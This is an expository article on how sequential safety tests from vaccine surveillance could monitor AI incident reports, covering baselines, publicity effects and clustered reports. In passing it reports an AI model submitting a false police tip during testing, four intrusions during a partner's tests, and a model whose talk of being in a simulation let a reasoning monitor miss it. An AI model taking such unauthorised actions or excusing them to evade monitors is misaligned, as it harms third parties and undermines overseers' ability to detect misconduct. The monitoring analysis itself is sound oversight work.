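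In the last of these, an Anthropic model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The department's system flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. A reporting deadline doesn't cover the first 72 of those days, before Anthropic knew about the tip.

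The pattern of these incidents over time depends on whether they are charted by date of discovery or date of occurrence. Anthropic's four intrusions were all discovered in July and August, so charting them by discovery makes them look like a sudden outbreak. They begin in January when charted by occurrence, but a monitor who checked in February, March or June would have seen none because they had not yet been discovered. Adding them later means revising totals that have already been tested, which the standard calculations don't allow.

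In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asks whether the company or its testing partner saw unusual network activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. The answers matter for statistics as well as accountability, because if nobody was checking, the absence of recorded incidents in earlier months is almost no evidence of how the models behaved then.

Public databases have even longer delays. Of the 119 dated incidents among the first 122 in Atherton's May–July list, about two-thirds happened before May and about two-fifths before 2026. The oldest is from 2020. In September, new entries in the database still included incidents from 2022 and 2024. Atherton explains that some entries come from new stories and others from working through older reporting, so the delay depends on the editor's priorities as well as how quickly the news emerged.

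Vaccine teams adjust for late records, but their method works only if the delay is stable. For AI incidents, the delay can change abruptly when somebody starts a search or improves a monitor. Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring. If it now finds incidents within days, while older searches continue to turn up incidents from earlier in the year, its count by discovery date will rise for a while even if models misbehave no more often.

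### No settled baseline

Calculating the expected count requires a stable definition of an event, a history of comparable models and a measure of use, and AI incident data have serious problems with all three.

Sources define incidents differently, and even one source's definition can leave room for judgement. Before the false police tip, Anthropic had forbidden the model several kinds of action, such as buying things, opening accounts and giving out personal information, but it had not forbidden sending in web forms. Whether the tip was a control incident under the federal guidance may depend on whether the model broke an *implicit* policy. Matias and Zhang argue that transparency efforts will remain unreliable without standards for reporting and analysing incidents.

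Developers can also reinterpret an incident. In July, Anthropic described its first three intrusions as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, the company concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their conduct misaligned. A monitor counting only misaligned conduct would have excluded these incidents in July and added them later, raising its count without any new events.

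Past models are an uncertain guide to new ones. Anthropic was testing an early version of Opus 4.6 in January and released Opus 5.5 in September, with at least Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 in between. Models can also differ greatly. In a simulated test that Anthropic based on one of the intrusions, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that simulated results may not carry over to the real world, but they give little reason to assume a constant baseline across models.

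The chance of detecting an incident can also differ between models. Anthropic checked whether new monitors that read models' written reasoning would have caught the three intrusions disclosed in July. The monitors would have caught two but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because its reasoning described the environment as simulated. If a new model writes more persuasive excuses for its conduct, such a monitor will flag fewer incidents and the model will appear safer.

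Public records often don't identify the model version. Among the first 122 incidents in the May–July list, 11 titles name ChatGPT or one of its models, and only one specifies which model. At that rate, the database would collect about 13 ChatGPT incidents a quarter. By the rule of thumb described earlier, a test with 20 expected events needs about 100 past events for its baseline, which would take almost two years to collect. That baseline would mix several models and harms as different as stalking and false citations in court filings.

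Use is changing just as quickly, and a count of conversations may not capture the change. In each run in Anthropic's four intrusions, the model worked actively for roughly ten to 34 hours. A developer that counted such a run as one conversation would weight it the same as a request for a recipe. Hours of activity or actions taken might be a better measure for agents, but a shift from chatting to browsing and handling money would still change the risk per hour. Matias and Zhang report that Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly reached more than four million users after its release in September, so a baseline from the summer could already be out of date.

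No published study appears to have applied the MaxSPRT, or any similar sequential test, to AI incident data. Public trackers compare one month or quarter with another, but they don't adjust their thresholds for repeated looks or state a false alarm probability. A sequential test wouldn't help much for most of these sources, because nobody can supply the expected count it requires.

Developers are in the best position to try. They can separate complaints by model version, remove obvious duplicates and compare the total with their own usage logs. They lose this advantage when they release a model's weights publicly, because other people can then run the model on their own computers. Matias and Zhang note that the developer often cannot observe incidents in that case, and it also has no reliable record of use.

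## What happens when the baseline is wrong or publicity changes reporting

The MaxSPRT's 5% false alarm probability depends on an estimate of the expected count. If the estimate is too low, ordinary events look like an excess. Kulldorff and Silva's power calculations show how large the effect of this error is, although they were not designed to study it, because a baseline that is too low affects the test in exactly the same way as a dangerous product.

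### False alarms from a baseline that is too low

Suppose the developer expects three reports a week, but the new model's users complain more readily than the old model's and would send 4.5 a week even if nothing were wrong. The count then follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5μ. A model that really multiplied the risk by 1.5, monitored against a correct baseline, would produce the same distribution and so the same chance of an alarm. The published power at RR = 1.5 is therefore also the false alarm probability when the true baseline is 1.5 times the assumed one:

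| Surveillance length (T) | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 6 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.0% | 22.4% | 25.5% | – |
| 10 | 28.0% | 32.1% | 35.8% | 39.1% |
| 20 | 45.0% | 49.2% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| 50 | 80.3% | 82.9% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

If the true baseline is twice the assumed one and T = 20, the false alarm probability is 92.1% with no minimum event count and 95.7% with a minimum of ten events.

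A higher minimum makes false alarms slightly more likely in every row because it lowers the threshold for later events, which helps the test detect a false excess as much as a real one. It rules out only early alarms, which are a small part of the problem. With no minimum and T = 20, false alarms come after 8.7 expected events on average, and an alarm at that point requires 18 events.

Longer surveillance increases false alarms much more. If the count stays at 1.5 times the expected number, extending surveillance from T = 20 to T = 100 raises the false alarm probability from 45% to 98%, although the same extension adds power with little drawback when the baseline is right. The LLR grows by about 0.11 per expected event for as long as monitoring continues, while the critical value rises only from 3.63 to 3.95. The alarm in the longer test comes after about 30 expected events on average.

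Underestimating the baseline by even a modest amount can cause frequent false alarms in a long test. Li, Stewart and Rose (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sequential Analysis in Post-licensure Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, simulated ten evenly spaced looks at vaccine data with a true relative risk of 1.2. The MaxSPRT raised an alarm in 21% of runs with about 70 expected events, 38% with 140 and 71% with 280. A harmless product would have the same false alarm rates if its true baseline were 20% higher than assumed.

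A baseline that is too high hides real harm. The test responds to the true relative risk multiplied by the true baseline and divided by the assumed baseline. If the developer assumes six reports a week when three is correct, a model that doubles the risk looks harmless and has only a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. A model that triples the risk appears to have a relative risk of 1.5, and with T = 20 and no minimum event count, the test misses it 55% of the time.

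### A news story partway through surveillance

Publicity can suddenly make a correct baseline wrong. Suppose the developer monitors complaints with T = 20 and M = 4, which gives a critical value of 3.176. After a little over three weeks, ten reports have arrived, as expected. A newspaper then runs a story about the model, and users start reporting three times as large a share of incidents as before, even though the model has not changed.

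After x more expected events, the average count is 10 + 3x against 10 + x expected, so

LLR = −2x + (10 + 3x) ln((10 + 3x)/(10 + x))

This reaches the critical value of 3.176 when x is about 5.5, or 13 days after the story. The minimum count doesn't prevent the alarm, because the total passed that minimum four weeks ago. With no minimum, the critical value would be 3.628 and the alarm would come about a day later.

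If reporting only doubles, the average count never brings the LLR up to the alarm threshold. By the end of surveillance, the average is 30 reports against 20 expected, which gives an LLR of 2.16. But actual counts vary, and 33 reports by then would trigger an alarm. The final count reaches 33 at least 28% of the time if reporting doubles, and at least 92% of the time if it triples.

The length of the surge matters too. If reporting triples for one week and then returns to normal, the average count is 19 against 13 expected, and the LLR peaks at about 1.2. A second week at the tripled rate takes the LLR past the threshold.

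A news story on launch day would be worse, because the apparent relative risk would be 3 for the whole test. At nine reports a week, the fourth report arrives after about three days on average. The minimum would prevent an alarm on the first three reports, but with T = 20 a later alarm would be almost certain.

### How much publicity changes reporting

Reports about an antidepressant in New Zealand rose far more than threefold after news coverage. In 2017, the government's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of venlafaxine. Newspapers reported some patients' complaints about it in February and April 2018, and the country's most-watched television news programme ran four items between September and November. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports that reached the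 national adverse reaction centre. The monthly average was 6 before any coverage, 25.5 during the newspaper period and 79 during the television period.

A thirteenfold rise like that would push the developer's complaint count over the threshold in about two days. The rise was also temporary. Of the 341 reports received from August 2018 to March 2019, 317 came in the four months with television coverage. The other 24 came in the remaining four months, an average of six a month, which was the same as before the coverage.

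Symptoms named on air generally rose more than others, though the others rose too:

| Side effect | Named on television? | Monthly reports before | Monthly reports after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Brain zaps | Yes | 0 | 7.0 |
| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome | No | 0.4 | 4.3 |

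An average of 0.2 reports a month is one report in five months, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The increase was statistically significant by both methods for suicidal thoughts, but not for foggy brain or brain zaps.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect side effects notice ordinary symptoms and blame the medicine. So publicity may have changed what patients experienced as well as what they reported. News about an AI model could also have both effects. If a story describes a way to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions, some readers will report old incidents and others will try the method. The second group creates new incidents, but these don't mean that the model has become worse.

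Vaccine reports also rise with public attention, but that effect is harder to separate from other causes. In the southern Italian region studied in *Did the New Italian Law on Mandatory Vaccines Affect Adverse Event Following Immunization's Reporting?*, reports rose from 18 to 51 after a 2017 law made several vaccines compulsory. Across Italy, the rate rose from 7.9 to 11.1 per 100,000 inhabitants between 2016 and 2017. Parliament was debating the law at the time, a new website had made reporting easier, and more children were being vaccinated. An AI developer could use its usage logs to adjust for increased use, but not for publicity or easier reporting.

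In Denmark, negative attention to the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine from 2013 coincided with more reports of suspected harm. According to *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark*, uptake fell from around 90% among girls born in 1998–2000 to 54% among those born in 2003. Publicity can therefore change who uses a product as well as how often users report harm. The expected number of events falls with use, but people who keep using an AI model after a scandal may differ from those who leave, so the old baseline may not fit them.

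The Danish case also shows that harm reports can lead to news coverage, as well as follow from it. *Application of real-time global media monitoring and 'derived questions' for enhancing communication* found that Denmark had more articles about HPV vaccines than any other European country in late 2015. But Danish authorities were already receiving reports of suspected reactions at higher rates, and they had asked for the European safety review that much of the coverage was about. A developer can't simply discard every report that follows a news story, because a real rise in harm may have prompted the story.

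### Allowing for a short history

A baseline can also be wrong by chance, because it is estimated from a limited number of past events. If the developer's baseline of three reports a week comes from 15 reports in five weeks, chance alone would typically move it by about 26% in either direction. The ordinary MaxSPRT does not account for this variation.

*A conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test for pharmacovigilance* (2010) introduced a version of the test that takes it into account. The conditional MaxSPRT treats the historical count as random too, and asks whether the past and present data could share a single unknown rate. Suppose there were h events during past use V, and there have been k events during new use P. If the two periods share a rate, the best estimate of it is r = (h + k)/(V + P). When the present rate is higher than the past one, the test statistic is

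LLR = h ln((h/V)/r) + k ln((k/P)/r)

If nine reports arrive in the first week, after 15 in the previous five weeks, the shared rate is 24/6 = 4 a week. The LLR is 15 ln(3/4) + 9 ln(9/4) = 2.98, compared with 3.89 when the baseline is treated as known, so the short history weakens the evidence. With 300 past reports over 100 weeks, the LLR would be 3.83, almost the same as with a known baseline.

Silva and Maro recommend this test when the historical group is less than five times the size of the planned surveillance group. They also describe how to set its thresholds without knowing the underlying rate, using only the ratio of new use to past use when each event arrives. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) provides exact critical values, power and times to alarm.

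The conditional test does not correct for publicity, because it still assumes that a harmless product has the same event rate in both periods. If a news story triples reporting, that assumption is false, and collecting more history only strengthens the statistical evidence of a difference. The developer with 300 past reports and nine in the first week gets an LLR of 3.83 whether the model is three times as harmful or its users are three times as likely to report harm.

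Using a longer history of reports may make the baseline worse. A hundred weeks of reports would probably cover several earlier models and a very different population of users. Averaging over them would reduce chance error, but it would include conditions that no longer apply.

*Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* (Lai, Arshad and colleagues, 2022) explains that the pandemic made this problem worse for vaccine baselines because people visited doctors much less often and caught fewer infections.

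### Measuring the error with outcomes the product cannot cause

Investigators who can't list every source of error may still be able to measure the total by running the same comparison on *negative controls*, outcomes that the product can't cause. If the baseline is correct, each control should give a ratio near 1, so any consistent departure from 1 is error.

Schuemie and colleagues call the next step *empirical calibration*. Their H1N1 vaccine study used 93 negative controls, including a bruised toe and hepatitis C. The calibrated test works as follows:

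1. Estimate the rate ratio for each negative control and take its logarithm, which would be zero without error.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the underlying errors, after allowing for the spread that small counts would produce by chance. Its mean measures the typical bias, and its standard deviation measures how much the bias varies between outcomes.
3. Simulate the surveillance of a harmless product many times, for example a million. At each look, draw an error from the fitted distribution, adjust the expected count by it, and draw a Poisson count.
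4. Find the highest LLR in each simulated run, and set the critical value so that no more than 5% of the runs exceed it.

The investigators refit the distribution at every look, so the threshold changes as they learn more about the error. With monthly looks over nine months, the tests wrongly raised alarms for these shares of the negative controls:

| Correction | Historical baseline | Self-controlled comparison |
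|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated looks (MaxSPRT) | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| For systematic error (calibration) | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With a historical baseline, calibration removed more false alarms than the correction for repeated looks, and it took both to bring the false alarm rate close to 5%. The second column compares the 28 days after vaccination with other times in the same people's records during the same flu season. Year-to-year changes can't bias that comparison, and calibration had little bias left to correct.

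These results come from the negative controls. The researchers tested each one with an error distribution fitted to the others, which shows that the errors for some negative controls, such as bruised toes, are a fair guide to the errors for others, such as hepatitis C. They still had to assume that the error for a real safety concern comes from the same distribution. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", but a smaller one than assuming no error at all. The assumption is weakest for harms in the news, because publicity affects them much more than it affects the negative controls.

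Calibration also makes real harm harder to detect. Suppose the fitted errors have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, as in one of the paper's simulations. A typical harmless outcome then appears about 22% too common. If a single test finds nine reports where three were expected, calibration raises the one-sided p-value from about 0.0005 to 0.01. That result is still significant, but a small excess never would be, however many reports accumulate. The observed rate would have to be at least 1.7 times the assumed baseline, because harmless outcomes exceed that ratio 5% of the time.

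In a larger evaluation, *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) tested historical baselines on four kinds of vaccine in four American databases. They used the same kind of negative controls and created artificial positive ones by adding extra cases to the records. Without adjustment, the comparison wrongly flagged 30% to 100% of the negative controls but missed at most 10% of the positive ones.

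Of the 13 analyses that adjusted for age and sex, 12 still flagged at least 40% of the negative controls. Taking the baseline from the weeks after a routine doctor's visit cut the false alarm rate for H1N1 vaccine from 100% to 50% in one database but raised it from 50% to 80% in another. These results exclude any negative control whose rate in the general population changed by more than half during the study. Calibration brought the false alarm rate down to about the intended level, but the tests missed more of the real effects in every scenario.

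### Bayesian tests

A Bayesian test starts from a prior distribution for the relative risk and updates it as events arrive. Li, Stewart and Rose use a gamma distribution. If the prior is Gamma(α, β), then after y events against μ expected, the updated distribution is Gamma(α + y, β + μ). They raise an alarm when the narrowest interval containing 95% of the probability lies entirely above 1.

In VSD records of febrile seizures after influenza vaccination in 2010–2011, the Bayesian test raised an alarm at seven cases against 2.5 expected, when the interval was 1.04 to 3.83. The MaxSPRT raised one two weeks and about 34,000 doses later, at 15 cases against 4.1 expected. In the simulations, the Bayesian test also missed fewer slight increases in risk, 26–29% compared with 62% for the MaxSPRT when the relative risk was 1.2 and about 140 events were expected.

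Part of this advantage comes from accepting more false alarms, 6–10% against MaxSPRT's 0.8% in the same scenario. MaxSPRT's rate was so low because its threshold was designed for continuous testing, but the data were tested only ten times. A threshold calculated for ten tests would have made the comparison fairer.

The Bayesian test also takes the baseline as known, and its prior about the product's risk contains no information about reporting. As before, higher power comes with more false alarms when the assumed baseline is too low. If the true baseline were 1.2 times the assumed one, the Bayesian test would raise a false alarm for a harmless product in 71–74% of runs, compared with 38% for the MaxSPRT.

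Bu, Schuemie and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction*, add that information by using negative controls. At each look, they use the controls to estimate the distribution of errors, then correct the vaccine's estimated effect accordingly. They raise an alarm if the probability that the true relative risk is above 1 passes a chosen level, such as 95%. In tests on six American databases covering more than 360 million patients, they found false alarm rates of about 27% for the MaxSPRT and 5% for their method. When they set both methods to the same false alarm rate, theirs detected more of the real effects.

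Much of the reduction in false alarms must come from the negative controls, since Schuemie and colleagues got a similar result by adding them to the MaxSPRT. But the Bayesian version has a practical advantage, because investigators don't have to fix the length of surveillance in advance. Bu and colleagues simulated investigators who planned 12 monthly MaxSPRT looks but continued to 24 with the same threshold. The false alarm rate was 6.6%, compared with 4.6% for investigators who had planned 24 looks. This flexibility would be convenient for a developer that doesn't know when it will replace a model, but the two-point increase in false alarms is small compared with the 27% that came from systematic error.

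### Negative controls for an AI model

The closest precedent for using negative controls on AI complaints is their use on voluntary vaccine reports. In *Non-parametric Bayesian mixture model to study adverse events of COVID-19 vaccines*, Turfah, Wen and Zhao (2023) expected people to report problems more readily after a COVID-19 vaccine than after a flu vaccine. VAERS doesn't record how many people received each vaccine, so they compared the share of each vaccine's reports that mentioned each problem. They chose 36 negative controls, each with at least 300 reports. A problem counted as a signal only if its association with the COVID-19 vaccines was probably stronger than that of nearly every control.

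The method removed much of the general excess in reporting. For the mRNA vaccines, it flagged 17 of 1,089 problems, but several of these, including loss of smell and death, may reflect COVID-19 infections around the time of vaccination, an error that didn't affect the controls. The paper's preferred model also missed myocarditis, a known effect of these vaccines, although a simpler model flagged it.

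Researchers disagree about what makes a good negative control. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, describe two approaches. In the first, each control must be unaffected by the product and must share the sources of bias of the outcome being studied. The second, calibration, requires only that the product not affect the controls, and uses many of them to cover the range of likely errors. Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100. An AI developer would struggle to find that many separate kinds of complaint with enough reports in each, so it would probably have to choose a few controls that meet the stricter standard.

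Complaints about billing or forgotten passwords would reveal a general change in reporting, such as one caused by a more prominent complaint button, because a new model should have little effect on them. They would not reveal the effect of publicity about a specific harm, since a story about leaked conversations gives users no reason to report a double charge. Even for a single drug in New Zealand, reports of the suicidal thoughts described on television rose more than reports of other side effects. If billing complaints stayed flat while reports of leaks tripled, the developer still couldn't rule out publicity as the cause.

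Complaints that turn out to concern another company's chatbot are a better comparison for detecting the effects of publicity. The developer's model can't have caused those incidents, and general news about AI could prompt both these complaints and reports about the developer's own model. But a story about one named product might affect the two very differently, and misdirected complaints may be too rare for a useful comparison.

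A stronger candidate for a control is new reports of the same kind of harm from incidents that predate the new model's launch. Suppose a story about leaks leads users to look through their old conversations. The new model can't have caused leaks that predate it, but the story prompts people to report those too. If reports of old and new leaks both triple, the rise is probably due to publicity. This control is imperfect because people remember recent incidents better and the unreported old ones eventually run out. The developer would also need logs good enough to date each incident.

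Small counts also make this control imprecise. If reports of old incidents rise from four in the week before the story to 12 in the week after, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to ninefold. Four weeks of data on each side, with 16 reports before and 48 after, would narrow the range to between 1.7-fold and 5.3-fold. But in the example with tripled reporting, the false alarm came after only 13 days, so the developer could use the control to interpret the alarm, but probably not to prevent it.

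Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will accept as a null result. This matters especially for a developer, which has a commercial reason to blame any rise in complaints on the news. Before launch, it could write down which controls it will use and how large a rise in them would count as evidence that reporting has changed. Alternatively, it could compare the new model with another in use at the same time, so that publicity affecting both largely cancels out.

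## What happens when reports are clustered or later corrected

When one incident produces several reports, the count varies more than the MaxSPRT assumes, even if the baseline gives the correct average. Ordinary variation can then look like evidence of harm. A minimum event count doesn't help if a single incident can supply all the required reports.

### Four reports from one incident

Suppose the developer expects three complaints a week and monitors them with T = 20 and M = 4, which gives a critical value of 3.176. The baseline is right and the model adds no risk, but every incident produces four complaints at once, so there are on average 0.75 incidents a week.

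The first incident takes the count from zero to four, which meets the minimum at once. Whether it raises an alarm depends on how early it comes:

LLR = (μ − 4) + 4 ln(4/μ)

This equals 3.176 at μ = 0.816, which is 46 hours after launch. The first incident arrives by then with probability 1 − e^(−0.816/4), or 18.4%. The probability of a false alarm from the first incident alone is therefore more than three times the 5% allowed for the whole surveillance.

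With no minimum event count, the critical value is 3.628, the deadline is μ = 0.709 and the probability is 16.2%. Requiring a minimum makes the problem slightly worse because it lowers the critical value, so the four reports can arrive later and still trigger a signal.

If each incident produces four reports, then k incidents when ν were expected give 4k reports when 4ν were expected, and the LLR is exactly four times what the incidents alone would give. Testing the reports against a threshold of 3.176 is therefore equivalent to testing independent incidents against 0.794, which is very low. The table gives the exact false alarm probabilities over the full 20 expected reports, or five expected incidents.

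| Minimum (reports) | Incidents needed | False alarm on the first incident | False alarm by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 36% |
| 4 | 1 | 18% | 40% |
| 6 | 2 | 0% | 34% |

With a minimum of six, the test cannot signal until a second incident occurs, but the false alarm probability is still about seven times the intended level. A minimum of eight also requires two incidents and has a lower critical value, so it would produce more false alarms than a minimum of six. If each incident produced ten reports, a test with a minimum of four would raise a false alarm 48% of the time.

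### Why clusters widen the count

Cloud computing has the same problem. Several of Microsoft's virtual machines can share one physical machine, so they all go down when it fails. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) models this as a *compound Poisson process*, in which failures occur independently and each causes a varying number of events, C. If failures occur at rate λ, the count of events over time t has mean λt × E[C] and variance λt × E[C²], where E denotes an average.

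A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. If reports always arrive in clusters of four, the variance is four times the mean, an excess called *overdispersion*. With 20 reports expected, the standard deviation is 4.5 if the reports are independent and 8.9 if they come in fours. A total of 33 reports, enough for an alarm at the end of the developer's test, is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean in the first case but only 1.5 in the second.

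The variance depends on the square of the cluster size, so a few large clusters raise it more than many small ones. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) grouped 895 posts on X about AI misconduct into 698 incidents, an average of 1.28 posts each. If the 197 extra posts were second reports of 197 different incidents, the variance would be about 1.4 times the mean. If they were spread evenly over the 14 incidents the researchers classed as viral, it would be 4.3 times the mean, slightly more than for fixed clusters of four.

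Even mild overdispersion can cause more false alarms. In a physics simulation with no real signal, *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026) found that false alarms began to increase when the variance was about 10% above the mean and kept increasing as overdispersion grew. This affected both the Bayesian and the conventional tests, since both had been derived for Poisson data.

### Reports that prompt other reports

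Reports can also cluster because one leads to another, as when a user posts about a leak and readers check their own accounts. A *self-exciting* process, or Hawkes process, describes this pattern. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, write the rate of arrivals at time t as

λ + Σ g(t − Tᵢ)

where λ is the background rate, Tᵢ are the times of earlier reports, and g measures how much each of them still raises the rate. The total area under g is the *branching ratio*, η, the average number of further reports that each report prompts directly. Those reports prompt others in turn, so each spontaneous report leads to an average of 1/(1 − η) reports, including itself. If η reached 1, the process would have no stable average.

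*A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) cites a 1974 proof that any self-exciting process with a stable, finite rate is equivalent to a Poisson process of clusters. Self-excitation therefore affects the test in the same way as fixed-size clusters, but more strongly for a given average cluster size, because the sizes vary. Over long periods, the variance of the number of reports is 1/(1 − η)² times the mean, where η is the average number of further reports that each report directly prompts. If η is 0.5, clusters average two reports, but the variance is four times the mean, as it is with fixed clusters of four.

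A developer could look for this in the old model's weekly counts. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) estimates η from how far the variance exceeds the mean. The estimate is usually too low when the counting periods are short, because a report on Sunday may prompt others on Monday, which fall in the next week's count. Excess variance alone doesn't show that reports prompt one another, because it also arises when several people report the same incident.

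The branching ratio, η, may change with publicity. If η rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the long-run number of reports increases by 25% without any additional incidents. The baseline is then too low, which adds to the problem of clustering.

### Counting incidents instead of reports

The most direct remedy is to merge reports of the same incident and test the number of incidents. This restores the 5% false alarm probability if incidents are independent and the baseline also counts incidents. The developer has less evidence than the number of reports suggests, because 20 expected reports in clusters of four are only five expected incidents. By Kulldorff and Silva's calculations, a test of that length with a minimum of three or six events has a 51–56% chance of detecting a doubled risk, compared with 94–95% for 20 expected independent events. Reaching 20 expected incidents would take about 27 weeks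 of monitoring instead of seven.

That loss isn't really a fault of merging, since four reports about one incident were never four independent pieces of evidence. Mistakes in merging are a separate problem. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) grouped records from three public databases into 9,001 incidents. Their software gathered records with similar text and dates within 45 days of each other, and a language model judged which ones described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records apart when unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong merge erases an incident. That rule is sensible for an archive, but in a harm monitor leftover duplicates increase false alarms, while erased incidents reduce statistical power.

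Reports of separate incidents could be wrongly merged most often when a model is dangerous. To catch the same incident described in different words, Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged posts about the same product and the same type of action within 60 days if their texts were similar enough. But a model with a tendency to delete files would produce many separate incidents that match these criteria. The researchers acknowledge that their method can both merge separate incidents and miss duplicates. A developer should be able to do better than a researcher working from public posts, because it can often check its logs to see whether two complaints concern the same conversation.

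Merging also leaves some clustering. A post about one leak may prompt a reader to report a different leak. A developer should keep both reports because they describe separate incidents, but the reports aren't independent.

### Grouping incidents with a common cause

Separate incidents can share a cause, as did Anthropic's four intrusions, which all occurred in one partner's tests. The AI Incident Database has a category for *variants*, which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defines as incidents that have the same causative factors as a known incident, produce similar harm and involve the same systems. A monitor could count a known incident and all its variants as one event.

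Taken literally, this rule of grouping reports by cause would hide the harms that surveillance exists to find. The MMRV vaccine caused every extra seizure, and investigators were right to count each one. If a defect in a new model leaks one user's data after another's, the rule would keep the count at one however many users were affected.

A better rule would group incidents only when they share a cause outside the model, such as a single attacker, a network outage or a misconfigured test. Those clusters would occur even with a harmless model, so they cause false alarms. Repeated failures that come from the model itself should be counted separately. Applying this rule requires an investigation, though, and the developer may not know the cause until after the alarm.

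### Raising the threshold for clustered data

A developer could instead keep counting reports and calculate a threshold that allows for clustering. If every incident produces exactly four reports, the correct critical value is four times the one for five expected incidents. With no minimum event count, that is 13.2, compared with 3.6 for independent reports.

For clusters of fixed size, Pandey and colleagues prove that, at any given false alarm rate, a test on clustered reports misses a real increase exactly as often as one that counts the underlying failures. They conclude that a violated assumption isn't by itself a reason to abandon a test. Their proof covers a single comparison of two groups, but the exact fourfold relationship above extends the idea to the MaxSPRT. When cluster sizes varied in their simulations, the test did worse than it would on ordinary Poisson data, although the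 gap shrank as the clusters grew.

Real cluster sizes vary, so the threshold needs a model of that variation. A common choice is the negative binomial distribution, which resembles the Poisson but has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* (2017) provides a method and free software, *gscounts*, for clinical trials that test such counts repeatedly. Silva and Kulldorff's package covers Poisson, binomial and multinomial data but not negative binomial counts. A developer that wanted a continuous test could simulate reports about a harmless model many times, with realistic clusters, and choose the threshold that 5% of runs exceed.

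With this approach, the developer doesn't have to decide which reports to merge, but does have to use past data to estimate how much cluster sizes vary. If no incident went viral under the old model, the estimate will be too low, and the first viral incident under the new model could set off a false alarm. If one incident in the past data drew hundreds of complaints, the threshold could be so high that the test misses most real problems.

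### What a minimum of four means in each unit

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the unit of counting among the field's unresolved questions. They ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. The answer determines what a minimum event count requires. Suppose a faulty component leaks data on three separate days, exposing 40 users, of whom 12 complain:

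| Unit | Count | What M = 4 requires | Has the count met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | Four complaints | Yes |
| People harmed | 40 | Four affected users | Yes |
| Incidents | 3 | Four separate leaks | No |
| Causes | 1 | Four different faults | No |

The number of reports can differ greatly from the number of harmful events they describe. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, an increase of at least 5,000-fold. The two measures differ because some entries describe one person, while others summarise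 a warning or statement about many users.

Kulldorff and Silva's advice to require three to six events applies to independent events, so for AI harm it should usually mean three to six incidents. The baseline and surveillance length must also be measured in incidents. In the running example, a developer that counts incidents but takes its expected count from old reports would set the baseline four times too high and miss even a tripled risk.

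Counting incidents also slows detection of a very dangerous model. At ten times the baseline rate, the first incident in the example arrives after about a day on average and the fourth after nearly four days. Each incident also counts once regardless of size, so the separate rule for grave harms would have to cover a single leak affecting a million users.

### When a counted event turns out to be wrong

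Even a careful count changes as staff merge duplicates and discard mistaken reports. These corrections can't undo an alarm that a sequential test has already raised, so every wrong event increases the chance of a false alarm. Silva and Maro simulated a harmless product with one expected event between tests, then added one, two or three events that weren't real. The probability of a false alarm rose from 4.8% to 8.5%, 11.9% and 17.0%, respectively.

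In their solution, *robust alpha spending*, investigators decide in advance how many wrong events the test should tolerate. They set the threshold at each look so that the chance of a false alarm stays within the spending plan even if the count contains that many errors. In practice, this raises the number of events needed for an alarm by the number of errors tolerated. The developer's two-look plan from an earlier section raised an alarm at eight reports after one week or 11 after two. To tolerate one error, it would require nine or 12. If one of the nine later proved to be a duplicate, the remaining eight would still justify the alarm.

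The table gives the simulated false alarm probabilities. Each comes from 1,000 runs, so differences of about one percentage point could be chance. With the allowance, Silva and Maro lengthen surveillance to keep at least 90% power to detect a doubled risk, as the last two columns show.

| Errors allowed | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors | Surveillance length (T) | Time to alarm at RR = 2, no errors |
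|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 17.0% | 18.4 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 7.7% | 12.8% | 18.5 | 18.5 |
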